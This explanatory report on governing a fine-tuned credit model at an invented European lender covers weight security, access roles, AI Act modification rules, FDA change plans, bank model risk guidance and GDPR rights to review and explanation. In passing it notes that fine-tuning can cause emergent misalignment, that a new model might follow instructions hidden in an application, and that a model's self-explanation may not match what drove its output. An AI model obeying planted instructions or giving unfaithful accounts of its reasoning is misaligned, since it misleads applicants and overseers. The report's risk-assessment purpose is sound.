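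Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, and makes a stolen disk useless, provided that a different team holds the keys. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption at rest does not stop someone who controls that server from reading them. Some processors can shield the weights from the server's operators. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the makers of these commercial chips do not claim that the chips resist physical attacks.

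The lender should log every time someone reads or exports a checkpoint, and keep the log where administrators can't edit it. Logs alone are too slow to prevent theft. CR-1.0 takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a connection of one gigabit per second can copy that in about two minutes. The lender should therefore block exports by default and require two people to approve any exception. It can also limit the speed of outgoing connections. The same copy would take about 36 hours at one megabit per second, which gives someone time to notice.

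The training run for CR-1.0 left 18 intermediate checkpoints. Each may contain customers' details, and checkpoints from late in a long run are likely to contain the most. When the lender approves the final model, it should delete all the checkpoints except any that are evidence in a dispute, and keep only the hashes and test scores of those it deletes. If it had done so in December 2027, it would have had 18 fewer files to find and delete after it discovered the broker's unlawful records. If it later needed similar checkpoints, it could repeat the run for about €60 of computing.

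Adapters need the same encryption, logging and approval as full checkpoints. An adapter contains everything the model learned from the private records, and anyone can download the public base model it works with. Adapters are easy to overlook because they are small. One with 0.3% as many weights as an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 48 megabytes and would fit on any phone.

Backups can undo these access and deletion controls. If the nightly backup copies the training folder, everyone who runs the backup system has access to the checkpoints, and a deleted file may survive in the backups for years. One useful check is to pick a checkpoint that the lender supposedly deleted and search every storage system for its hash.

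### The lender's access rules

The invented lender gives each role only the access it needs.

| Role | May do | May not do | Access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Start approved training runs and query the resulting checkpoints | Download checkpoints or add files to the registry | Up to 90 days per project |
| Model tester | Send any prompt to a candidate model and run leakage tests | Change or download weights | 30 days per candidate |
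| Head of credit risk | Read test results and approve a file's hash for a stated use | Open or change the file | While in the post |
| Deployment program | Copy approved files into the registry and load them onto servers | Load a file without a valid approval and signature | One deployment at a time |
| Loan officer | See recommendations on their own cases | Type prompts | While in the post |
| Storage administrator | Maintain storage and backups | Decrypt the files | While in the post |
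| Security officer | Manage keys, read access logs and withdraw access | Reach the stored files | While in the post |

The storage administrator has access to the stored files and the security officer holds the decryption keys, so no single person here can both reach a file and decrypt it.

A firm with ten employees can't fill seven roles, but it should at least stop people from approving models they trained, and send its access logs to an outside service where employees can't edit them.

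### Keeping the model inside a secure research environment

Hospitals and universities often want others to use a model trained on sensitive records. One solution is to keep the model with the records in a secure research environment, which British researchers usually call a trusted research environment. Approved researchers log in and work on the data there but can't download it. Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that covers the project, people, setting, data and outputs. To keep outputs safe, staff check every result before it leaves the environment.

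The NHS's Foresight model and all the patient data stay under NHS control inside NHS England's environment, according to NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), one of the research centres involved. ZME Science reports that Amazon Web Services and Databricks supply the computing but cannot see the data. It also quotes an NHS England director acknowledging that, with such rich data, nobody can be completely certain that a person couldn't be identified. This risk is a good reason to keep the model inside that environment, but keeping it there does not settle whether the project had permission to use the data.

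When researchers want to take a trained model out of a trusted research environment, staff find it harder to check than ordinary results. They can spot a table cell that describes only two patients, but they can't read millions of weights in the same way. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments*, a 2023 review by Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, concluded that existing guidelines did not deal satisfactorily with trained models. According to Smith, Albashir and colleagues in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, manual checks were already a major bottleneck for ordinary results.

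Two British projects worked on this problem. GRAIMATTER developed guidelines for releasing models from these environments, and SACRO added software. The resulting tool, AI-SDC's *SACRO-ML* (2025), is free and open source. According to the *SACRO technical deliverables report*, when a researcher asks to take a model out, the software runs several kinds of attack on it, including attempts to tell whose records were in the training data and to infer missing facts about those people. The software then produces a report with a recommendation for the staff.

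*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar open-source toolkit for models trained on coded health records. A failed test is a sound reason to refuse release, but a pass shows only that these particular attacks did not work. Release is also hard to reverse. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guide for the staff who check outputs, points out that nobody controls how people use a model once it has been released.

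### Release to vetted users

A second solution is to release the checkpoint only to people who have identified themselves and signed an agreement. PhysioNet, an American website for sharing medical research data, shares MIMIC, a large collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, this way. Applicants must complete training in research ethics and promise not to identify patients or pass the data on. PhysioNet tells users to treat models trained on the records as sensitive too, and to share them only through PhysioNet under the same agreement. Clinical-T5, a family of language models trained on the doctors' notes in MIMIC, is available on these terms.

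This gives researchers much more freedom, since they can run the model on their own computers and combine it with other data. But PhysioNet relies on their promises. It can withdraw access from someone who breaks the agreement, but it can't get the file back, and it may never learn of the breach.

Some researchers release nothing that could contain patients' details. Szep and colleagues published their code but not the weights they fine-tuned on sensitive records. Li, Qian and colleagues published only models trained on public datasets.

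A secure environment suits a model trained on a whole nation's identifiable histories, because a single leak could affect millions of people. Vetted release seems reasonable for a model that was trained on well de-identified records and has passed leakage tests. The lender has no reason to choose either, since nobody outside the lender needs its model.

### Frontier models need protection for other reasons

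The best-known security standards for weights are meant for the most advanced general-purpose models. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined five security levels. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND work. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal gangs or dishonest insiders, and level 5 could plausibly stop a government that has made the theft a top priority.

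Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard for level 5. They assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The developer would cut its network off from the internet and keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only signed and tested programs could run there, two people would have to authorise each critical operation, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave.

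The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models has a chapter on security for models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to protecting these models' unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and insiders until they publish or securely delete them. The commitment doesn't cover models less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because a thief could already download a more capable model.

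The same exemption would make no sense for a medical or credit model. CR-1.0 is no more dangerous generally than the public model it came from, but it may contain customers' details, and it is used to help decide who gets a loan. Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, therefore focuses on tampering. It requires providers to protect these systems against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance and, where appropriate, against corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained models and attacks on confidentiality.

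The GDPR also requires the lender to keep personal data secure. If personal data can be extracted from CR-1.0, the theft of a copy is probably a data breach. The lender would normally have to tell its data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of the theft. It would also have to tell customers if the risk to them was high.

A lender's likely attackers are criminals and its own staff, roughly those at level 3, so it does not need to keep its checkpoints in a building without an internet connection. Banks already defend customers' accounts against both kinds of attacker.

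### Public base models and vendors' servers

Anyone can download the base model, so the lender can control only what it added. Having the base model also makes those additions easier to study. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues observe that most memorisation tests check whether a model gives a text a higher probability than a reference model does. Someone who stole CR-1.0 could use the base model as that reference.

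A lender that fine-tunes through a vendor's online service never receives the file. This prevents its own staff from stealing the weights, and it leaves the lender in charge only of who may send requests to the model. The lender usually can't hash the file, inspect the vendor's access logs or confirm that the vendor has deleted old checkpoints, so it depends on the contract. The contract should cover:

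- which of the vendor's staff can see the training files and the weights
- how long the vendor keeps both, including in backups
- what the vendor will log and let the lender see
- how much notice the vendor will give before changing or withdrawing the model

Sending the records to a vendor also counts as sharing them. For example, PhysioNet's agreement bars users from sending MIMIC data to an ordinary online chatbot.

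### Tight access and outside scrutiny

Tighter access makes it harder for outsiders to find faults. Stibbe's team and Dufour and Duncan, all at Imperial College London, could study memorisation using American hospital records because PhysioNet lets vetted researchers download them. Nobody outside NHS England's environment can run the same tests on Foresight.

Outsiders could also write tests for staff at the institution that holds the model to run inside the secure environment, with only the scores released. Publicly available tools such as SACRO-ML make this practical. The institution should let outsiders choose at least some of the tests. Otherwise, it could pick only tests that its model will pass.

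Many questions can be answered with even less access. A consumer group that suspects the lender of discrimination could test CR-1.0 without its weights, by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or age and comparing the recommendations. The lender could offer this on a separate test server and limit the number of applications. Because the server would return only "approve" or "refuse", the group could learn a good deal about bias but very little about any customer. Official auditors may need to see more, including the records and the weights.

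## When must a retrained model be assessed again?

The hypothetical lender can't use CR-1.0 forever. New loan files arrive, the economy changes, and the lender has already had to retrain once because of the broker's 12,000 unlawful files. Each new version needs its own tests, but if every retraining also required a complete legal assessment, firms would put off even useful updates. European and American regulators have reached a similar compromise, which lets a firm make changes without a new assessment if it described them in advance.

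### Substantial modification

The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before launch. Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires another one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that does at least one of two things:

- affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy or bias
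- alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system

The amount of training does not matter here, although it does under the one-third compute threshold for general-purpose models. Training on ten new examples could be a substantial modification if it made a credit model less accurate for older applicants.

Planned changes are exempt because the provider has already examined their risks. Article 43(4) states this explicitly for systems that continue to learn after launch, provided that the technical documentation describes the changes. CR-1.0 does not learn between releases, so the lender would rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in the general definition. A promise to "improve the model from time to time" would hardly be enough, because it is too vague for anyone to assess the risks.

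If a customer makes the substantial modification, Article 25(1)(b) makes the customer the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't appear to require the customer to tell the original provider about the change. The original provider could therefore keep sending updates for a system that no longer matches the one it tested.

Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer's new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change didn't affect. This helps less with a fine-tuned model. Retraining CR-1.0 would not affect the loan officers' screen or the automatic logging, but nobody could say in advance which parts of the model's behaviour would stay the same.

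### A recruitment system

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used for training or testing, and adds a feature that judges applicants from video recordings. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider.

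Four smaller changes to the same system are harder to classify.

| Change | Who makes it | Reason for a new assessment | Reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for every job the company advertises | Retailer | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs | It still ranks outside applicants |
| Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications | Retailer | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind |
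| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Different people reach the shortlist | The retailer uses settings that the vendor supplied |
| A newer base model | Vendor | Accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned the swap |

Changing the cut-off can alter the system's effect on different groups without any retraining, even though it looks like the most harmless change. Suppose 30% of men and 20% of women score above the old cut-off, while 50% of men and 45% of women score above a new, lower one. A woman's chance of reaching the shortlist rises from two-thirds of a man's to nine-tenths, but raising the cut-off again would reverse this. A vendor that offers an adjustable cut-off should therefore test the whole range it allows.

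CERRE does not settle any of the four cases, because the answer depends largely on what the vendor's first assessment covered. The retailer should ask to see that assessment before changing anything, since three of the four changes could make the retailer a provider.

### A hospital with four connected systems

A planned update can be safe for the system it changes and still cause problems in other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and System C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. System D allocates beds based partly on C's output.

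A's vendor then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B's and C's vendors tested their systems with the old risk scores. If A used to class 30% of patients as high-risk and now classes only 20% that way, the 10% who are no longer high-risk get looser alarm thresholds on the ward, even though C itself has not changed.

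The Act's definition doesn't deal well with this, because it covers modifications to a particular system, and the danger here comes from the connection between several. CERRE presents the division of responsibility as an open question. In practice, only the hospital can see all four systems, so it should find out about updates in advance and test the systems together.

### The Commission's guidelines

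The European Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, which are listed among the planned documents in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The draft guidelines that came out in May 2026 deal only with which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on modification as forthcoming, and they do not appear to have come out since.

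Until they do, firms can use guidance on related laws. European guidance on medical devices includes a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, manufacturers should consider whether an update creates new threats or makes known ones more likely or more serious. The lender could similarly consider whether retraining creates new ways for the model to refuse applicants unfairly, or makes known ones more likely or more serious.

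### The FDA's change control plans

American medical device law has a more developed system. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 statute lets the agency authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

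FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes, with the performance it expects after each.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against limits set in advance, and release the update.
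- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

A plan can cover retraining on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy, or accepting the same kind of input from new equipment. It can also cover some changes in use, such as tuning the model for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The device must keep its intended use.

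One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original version did. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go straight into use. If the manufacturer finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, the manufacturer must make a new submission because the plan contained no tests for prediction.

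In another example, the manufacturer of ventilator software makes a change that its plan lists, but has to measure the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it also needs a new submission. Following the agreed method matters as much as making only the listed changes, because a firm that can choose its test afterwards can usually find one that its model passes.

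Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one of these plans. The researchers could not identify the barriers to wider use. They counted the plans and checked their contents, so the study does not show whether updates made under them were safe.

### An authorised plan for a device with a language model

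UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients report blood sugar readings by voice or chat, and the software calculates doses from rules their clinician has set. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the manufacturer describes it as the first authorised medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model. The FDA (2025) cleared the device and its change control plan together on 23 December.

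FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* refers to six categories of change in UpDoc's plan but lists only five:

- adjustments to default values and clinical definitions, such as the target range for blood sugar
- updates to the list of insulin products
- new dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates at meals
- changes to the interface, including new languages
- new ways of entering data

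Every automated test must pass after a change, and readings imported from another device must match manually entered ones exactly. The dosing rules must always give the same dose for the same inputs. None of the listed changes retrains or replaces a language model. UpDoc therefore shows that a product with a language model can have a change control plan, but it is not a precedent for a plan that lets the model itself change.

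The summary refers only to a "conversation service" and never mentions a language model. This may help explain why the Congressional Research Service's June 2026 brief, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, found no sign that the agency had authorised any device with generative AI.

The FDA has not settled how it will treat changes to generative AI models in medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper that covers updates by outside developers of the underlying model. The FDA (2026) invited comments until 19 October. The options range from keeping internal records to obtaining authorisation before each change, and include change control plans. Such a plan is hard to write for an outside developer's updates because the device's manufacturer may not know what will change,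 or when. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the manufacturer's copy stays the same until the manufacturer replaces it.

### Model risk management in banks

Banks had procedures for checking statistical models long before the AI Act. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main American guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

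The new guidance keeps the main elements of the old approach. A bank should normally validate a model before using it, by examining the model's design and assumptions and comparing its output with what happened. For a credit model, that would mean checking whether the borrowers it rated as safe repaid their loans. The reviewers need enough expertise and independence to criticise the model, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. SR 26-2 puts more weight on the quality of their review than on which department they belong to.

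The bank also keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand the risk of each one and of all of them together. The inventory could reveal, for instance, that five models depend on the same faulty data. After launch, the bank monitors whether each model still works as customers and markets change, and adjusts or rebuilds those that don't. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

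A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. If a bank replaces a statistical scorecard, which is covered, with a fine-tuned language model, the new model is probably excluded. The footnote doesn't define "generative", so a bank could argue either way about a language model that answers only "approve" or "refuse". The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance excludes, as part of their general risk management.

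American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves. The OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but the request was still only planned as of 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The guidance is unenforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

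A bank would still be wise to validate a fine-tuned credit model at least as carefully as a scorecard. It can't read a language model's weights the way it can read a scorecard's formula, so it has to rely more on testing and monitoring.

### The lender's change plan

American banking guidance does not bind the invented European lender, but its methods are useful for planning changes under the AI Act. In December 2027 the lender writes a change plan into its first conformity assessment. The plan allows it to retrain up to four times a year, starting from the same base model file and using its own loan files with the same fields. The purpose must remain the assessment of consumer loans up to €25,000. Each new version must also meet these limits:

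| Measure on the test files | CR-1.0 | Limit for later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with loan officers | 88% | At least 87% |
| Gap between women and men in mistaken refusals | 0.6 points | At most 2 points |
| Gap between applicants under 30 and older ones in mistaken refusals | 0.9 points | At most 2 points |
| Recommendations that change when only the applicant's sex or age changes | 0.4% | At most 1% |
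| Refusal of harmful requests | 85% | At least 83% |
| Applications recommended for approval | 58% | 55% to 61% |

A refusal counts as mistaken when the model recommends refusing someone whom a loan officer approved. This measure treats the officers as correct, so a model that copied their prejudices perfectly would pass. The fourth test, which uses pairs of invented applications, does not depend on the officers' decisions. The range for approvals protects other systems that rely on the recommendations, such as the lender's forecasts of how much money it will need.

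The limits must allow for chance. For a gap between two groups, the margin of error is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of mistaken refusal, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. Loan officers approved 4,800 women and 7,200 men in the test files, and CR-1.0 would have refused 10.4% of those women and 9.8% of those men. The margin is about 1.1 percentage points. A limit of 0.7 points would therefore block many harmless updates by chance, while a limit of 2 points makes a reasonable allowance for chance variation.

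All the limits are relative to CR-1.0, not to the previous version. If agreement could fall by one point with each new version, five updates could reduce it from 88% to 83% without breaking the rule. The lender adds recent files to the test set every year and runs CR-1.0 on them too, so that it compares both versions on the same applicants.

Someone who did not train the new version runs the tests. The lender also keeps the previous lawful version ready in case the update fails in use.

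Three updates show how the plan works.

In June 2028, the lender retrains the model as **CR-1.1** without the broker's 12,000 files and also removes the broker's files from the test set. CR-1.1 agrees with loan officers 87.8% of the time, and the gap between women and men is 0.7 points. It passes the other tests too. The change is within the plan and needs no new assessment, but the lender must correct its technical documentation, which gave the wrong origin for those files.

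**CR-1.2, January 2029.** The lender adds loan files from 2025 to 2028, and agreement rises to 89.5%. Mistaken refusals fall from 9.8% to 6.9% for men but only from 10.4% to 10.3% for women, so the gap grows to 3.4 percentage points. The plan covers this kind of retraining but not this result. Putting CR-1.2 into service would probably be a substantial modification, although neither group is worse off than before. The lender can look for the cause and retrain, or do a new assessment and try to justify the gap.

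**CR-2.0, March 2029.** The lender fine-tunes a newer base model on the same files. The result meets every limit but still needs a new assessment, because the plan covers only the old base model. The six tests were chosen for that model, and a new one could fail in ways they don't measure. For example, it might be easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in an application.

### Who checks the plan?

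One objection to broad plans is that they let providers approve their own future changes. CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider could list every change it can think of, set loose limits and never need a second assessment.

The FDA reduces this danger by reviewing each plan before it authorises the device, and by asking for a small number of changes that the manufacturer can test. The European system is weaker because the provider of a credit model normally carries out its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to read the lender's plan unless an authority later asks for it. Even a plan written in good faith covers only the failures its authors thought to measure, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that fine-tuning can cause others.

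Fully reassessing a model after every retraining would be expensive. If a full assessment took four people six weeks, monthly retraining would require 288 person-weeks a year, or more than six people working full-time. A firm with fewer staff would retrain less often, so applicants would face an outdated model for longer. The firm might even hesitate to fix a known bias. CERRE therefore wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification. Its series of papers had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, but repeated assessments would still be a real cost to smaller firms.

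CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Comparing every version with CR-1.0 does this for the lender, but only for the six things measured. A complete reassessment every two years, with some tests chosen by people who did not help write the plan, would cost far less than one after every update. It would also be more likely to find a problem that the plan's authors had missed.

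## When must a person review a decision, and what appeal is owed to the person affected?

The hypothetical lender's tests measure CR-1.0's performance across thousands of files, so they can't show whether the model was right to recommend refusing application 88412. Somebody has to review the applicant's own case to determine that. Whether she can insist on a review depends on where she lives, what she applied for and how much of the decision the lender left to the model.

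### Four kinds of protection

People often use "human oversight" to mean any of four things:

- **Oversight** means watching the system while it runs. The lender's head of credit risk notices that approvals have fallen from 58% to 49% in a week and switches the model off.
- **Prior review** happens before a decision takes effect. A loan officer reads the file and decides whether to follow the recommendation.
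- **Reconsideration** happens afterwards, on request. A different officer looks at the refusal again and can reverse it.
- **Explanation** tells the applicant why the lender refused her. It changes nothing by itself, but without it she may not know what to dispute.

A law can require an explanation, human oversight or human review of individual decisions without requiring the others. American credit law requires an explanation but no human reviewer. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight but almost never requires a person to review an individual decision.

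### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
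- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. It normally has a month to respond to such a request, and can extend this by two months in complex cases. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on special-category data, such as data about health or religion.

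For years, it was unclear whether a company that only supplied a score was making a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the decisions.

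The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if the person affected never complains.

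The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal scholars, points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. A bank that gives a score modest weight alongside several other factors could therefore argue that the ruling doesn't apply.

### When a loan officer signs the refusal

The lender's case is different because the lender uses its own model and a loan officer makes the final decision. If the officer's involvement is real, Article 22 does not apply. Guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

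The lender can check this with figures it already has. Officers decided the cases in its test files without seeing a recommendation from CR-1.0, and they approved about one in seven of the applicants the model would have refused. If officers who do see the recommendation approve only one in a hundred such applicants, it is more likely that they have stopped judging for themselves than that the model has improved their judgment. The lender would then have trouble arguing that its decisions are not solely automated.

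Article 22 also gives firms an incentive to add a hurried human reviewer to automated refusals, because they can then claim that they do not owe the appeal required for fully automated ones.

For consumer loans, the EU's new consumer credit directive largely removes this incentive. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her, it must tell her without delay and mention the automated processing and how to contest the result. The applicant in case 88412 therefore has a right to reconsideration, however carefully the first officer read her file.

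### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

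An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data would earn the same value. He also wanted her to receive a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, in plain language, and clear about which of her data the company used, even if the model is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information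 to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This suits a fine-tuned language model, because the lender can find the answer by experiment. For application 88412, the lender's records show an income of €2,600 a month and spending of €2,350. The lender reruns the application several times, reducing spending by €50 each time. CR-1.0 recommends refusal down to €1,950 and approval at €1,900 and below, which the lender can explain in one sentence of a letter.

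Changing one figure at a time misses combinations, such as a slightly smaller loan with slightly lower spending. A language model's output can also vary erratically with small changes in the input, so the lender should test values on both sides of the apparent threshold before telling an applicant about it.

The court asked for the principles *actually applied*. Asking a language model to explain its own recommendation would be easier, but its answer, probably a fluent paragraph about affordability, might have little to do with what drove the result. A plausible reason that played no part in the refusal would lead the applicant to dispute the wrong thing.

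### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which firms may make automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. It would also settle a dispute about the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. A lender could always pay people to assess loan applications, so it is debatable whether automation is ever necessary for a loan. Under the proposal, the exception could apply even if a person could have made the decision.

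Critics think this concedes too much. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a move away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that it replaces a prohibition with limited exceptions. The practical change would be smaller than these descriptions suggest, because the exceptions and the right to human intervention would remain. But a lender that now keeps loan officers because it is unsure whether it can rely on the contract exception would have less reason to keep them.

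The member states' governments have been more cautious. An early draft of their position appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, kept the wording about a person's right. But its preamble would let a firm automate a decision that a person could also make, though the firm should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

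The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Article 22 is therefore still in force unchanged.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It does not require a person to approve every decision. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

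The Act requires a check of individual results in one narrow case. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for credit or recruitment.

For the lender, Article 14 is largely about what the loan officer's screen shows. If it displays "REFUSE" in red and the bank statements are three menus away, the officer is allowed to disagree but has little information in view to base a disagreement on. Requiring a written justification for approving against the recommendation, but not for refusing, also makes it harder to disagree. Providers have little official guidance on these choices. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 only one of the Act's harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it deals with quality management.

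Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The lender is both provider and deployer, so it cannot blame a vendor for a bad screen or a customer for untrained staff.

Under Article 86, someone affected by a significant decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a human made the decision, as long as it was based on the system's output and the person affected believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline and gives her no right to a new decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for consumer credit the directive will probably matter more.

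### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before it first uses CR-1.0, the lender must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The duty falls on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
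- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what could harm them
- who will oversee it
- what the firm will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The lender sends the results to the market surveillance authority. It therefore has to design its appeal process before it refuses any applications.

The Act does not specify how to rate the risks. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes one method, which the law professor Alessandro Mantelero prepared for researchers seeking EU funding. It rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, according to how likely the harm is, how many people it could affect, how serious it would be and how hard to undo. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, so a lender could not offset a high risk of discrimination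 with excellent data security.

The method is advice with no official status under the Act, but its warning about existing practice is useful. Many firms already do data protection impact assessments under the GDPR and, according to the note, these give limited attention to other rights. The lender can reuse its description of the data, but an assessment limited to privacy would miss the most likely harm, an unfair refusal.

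### Britain's 2025 data law

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026 British firms have been able to make significant automated decisions on most lawful grounds, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use special-category data.

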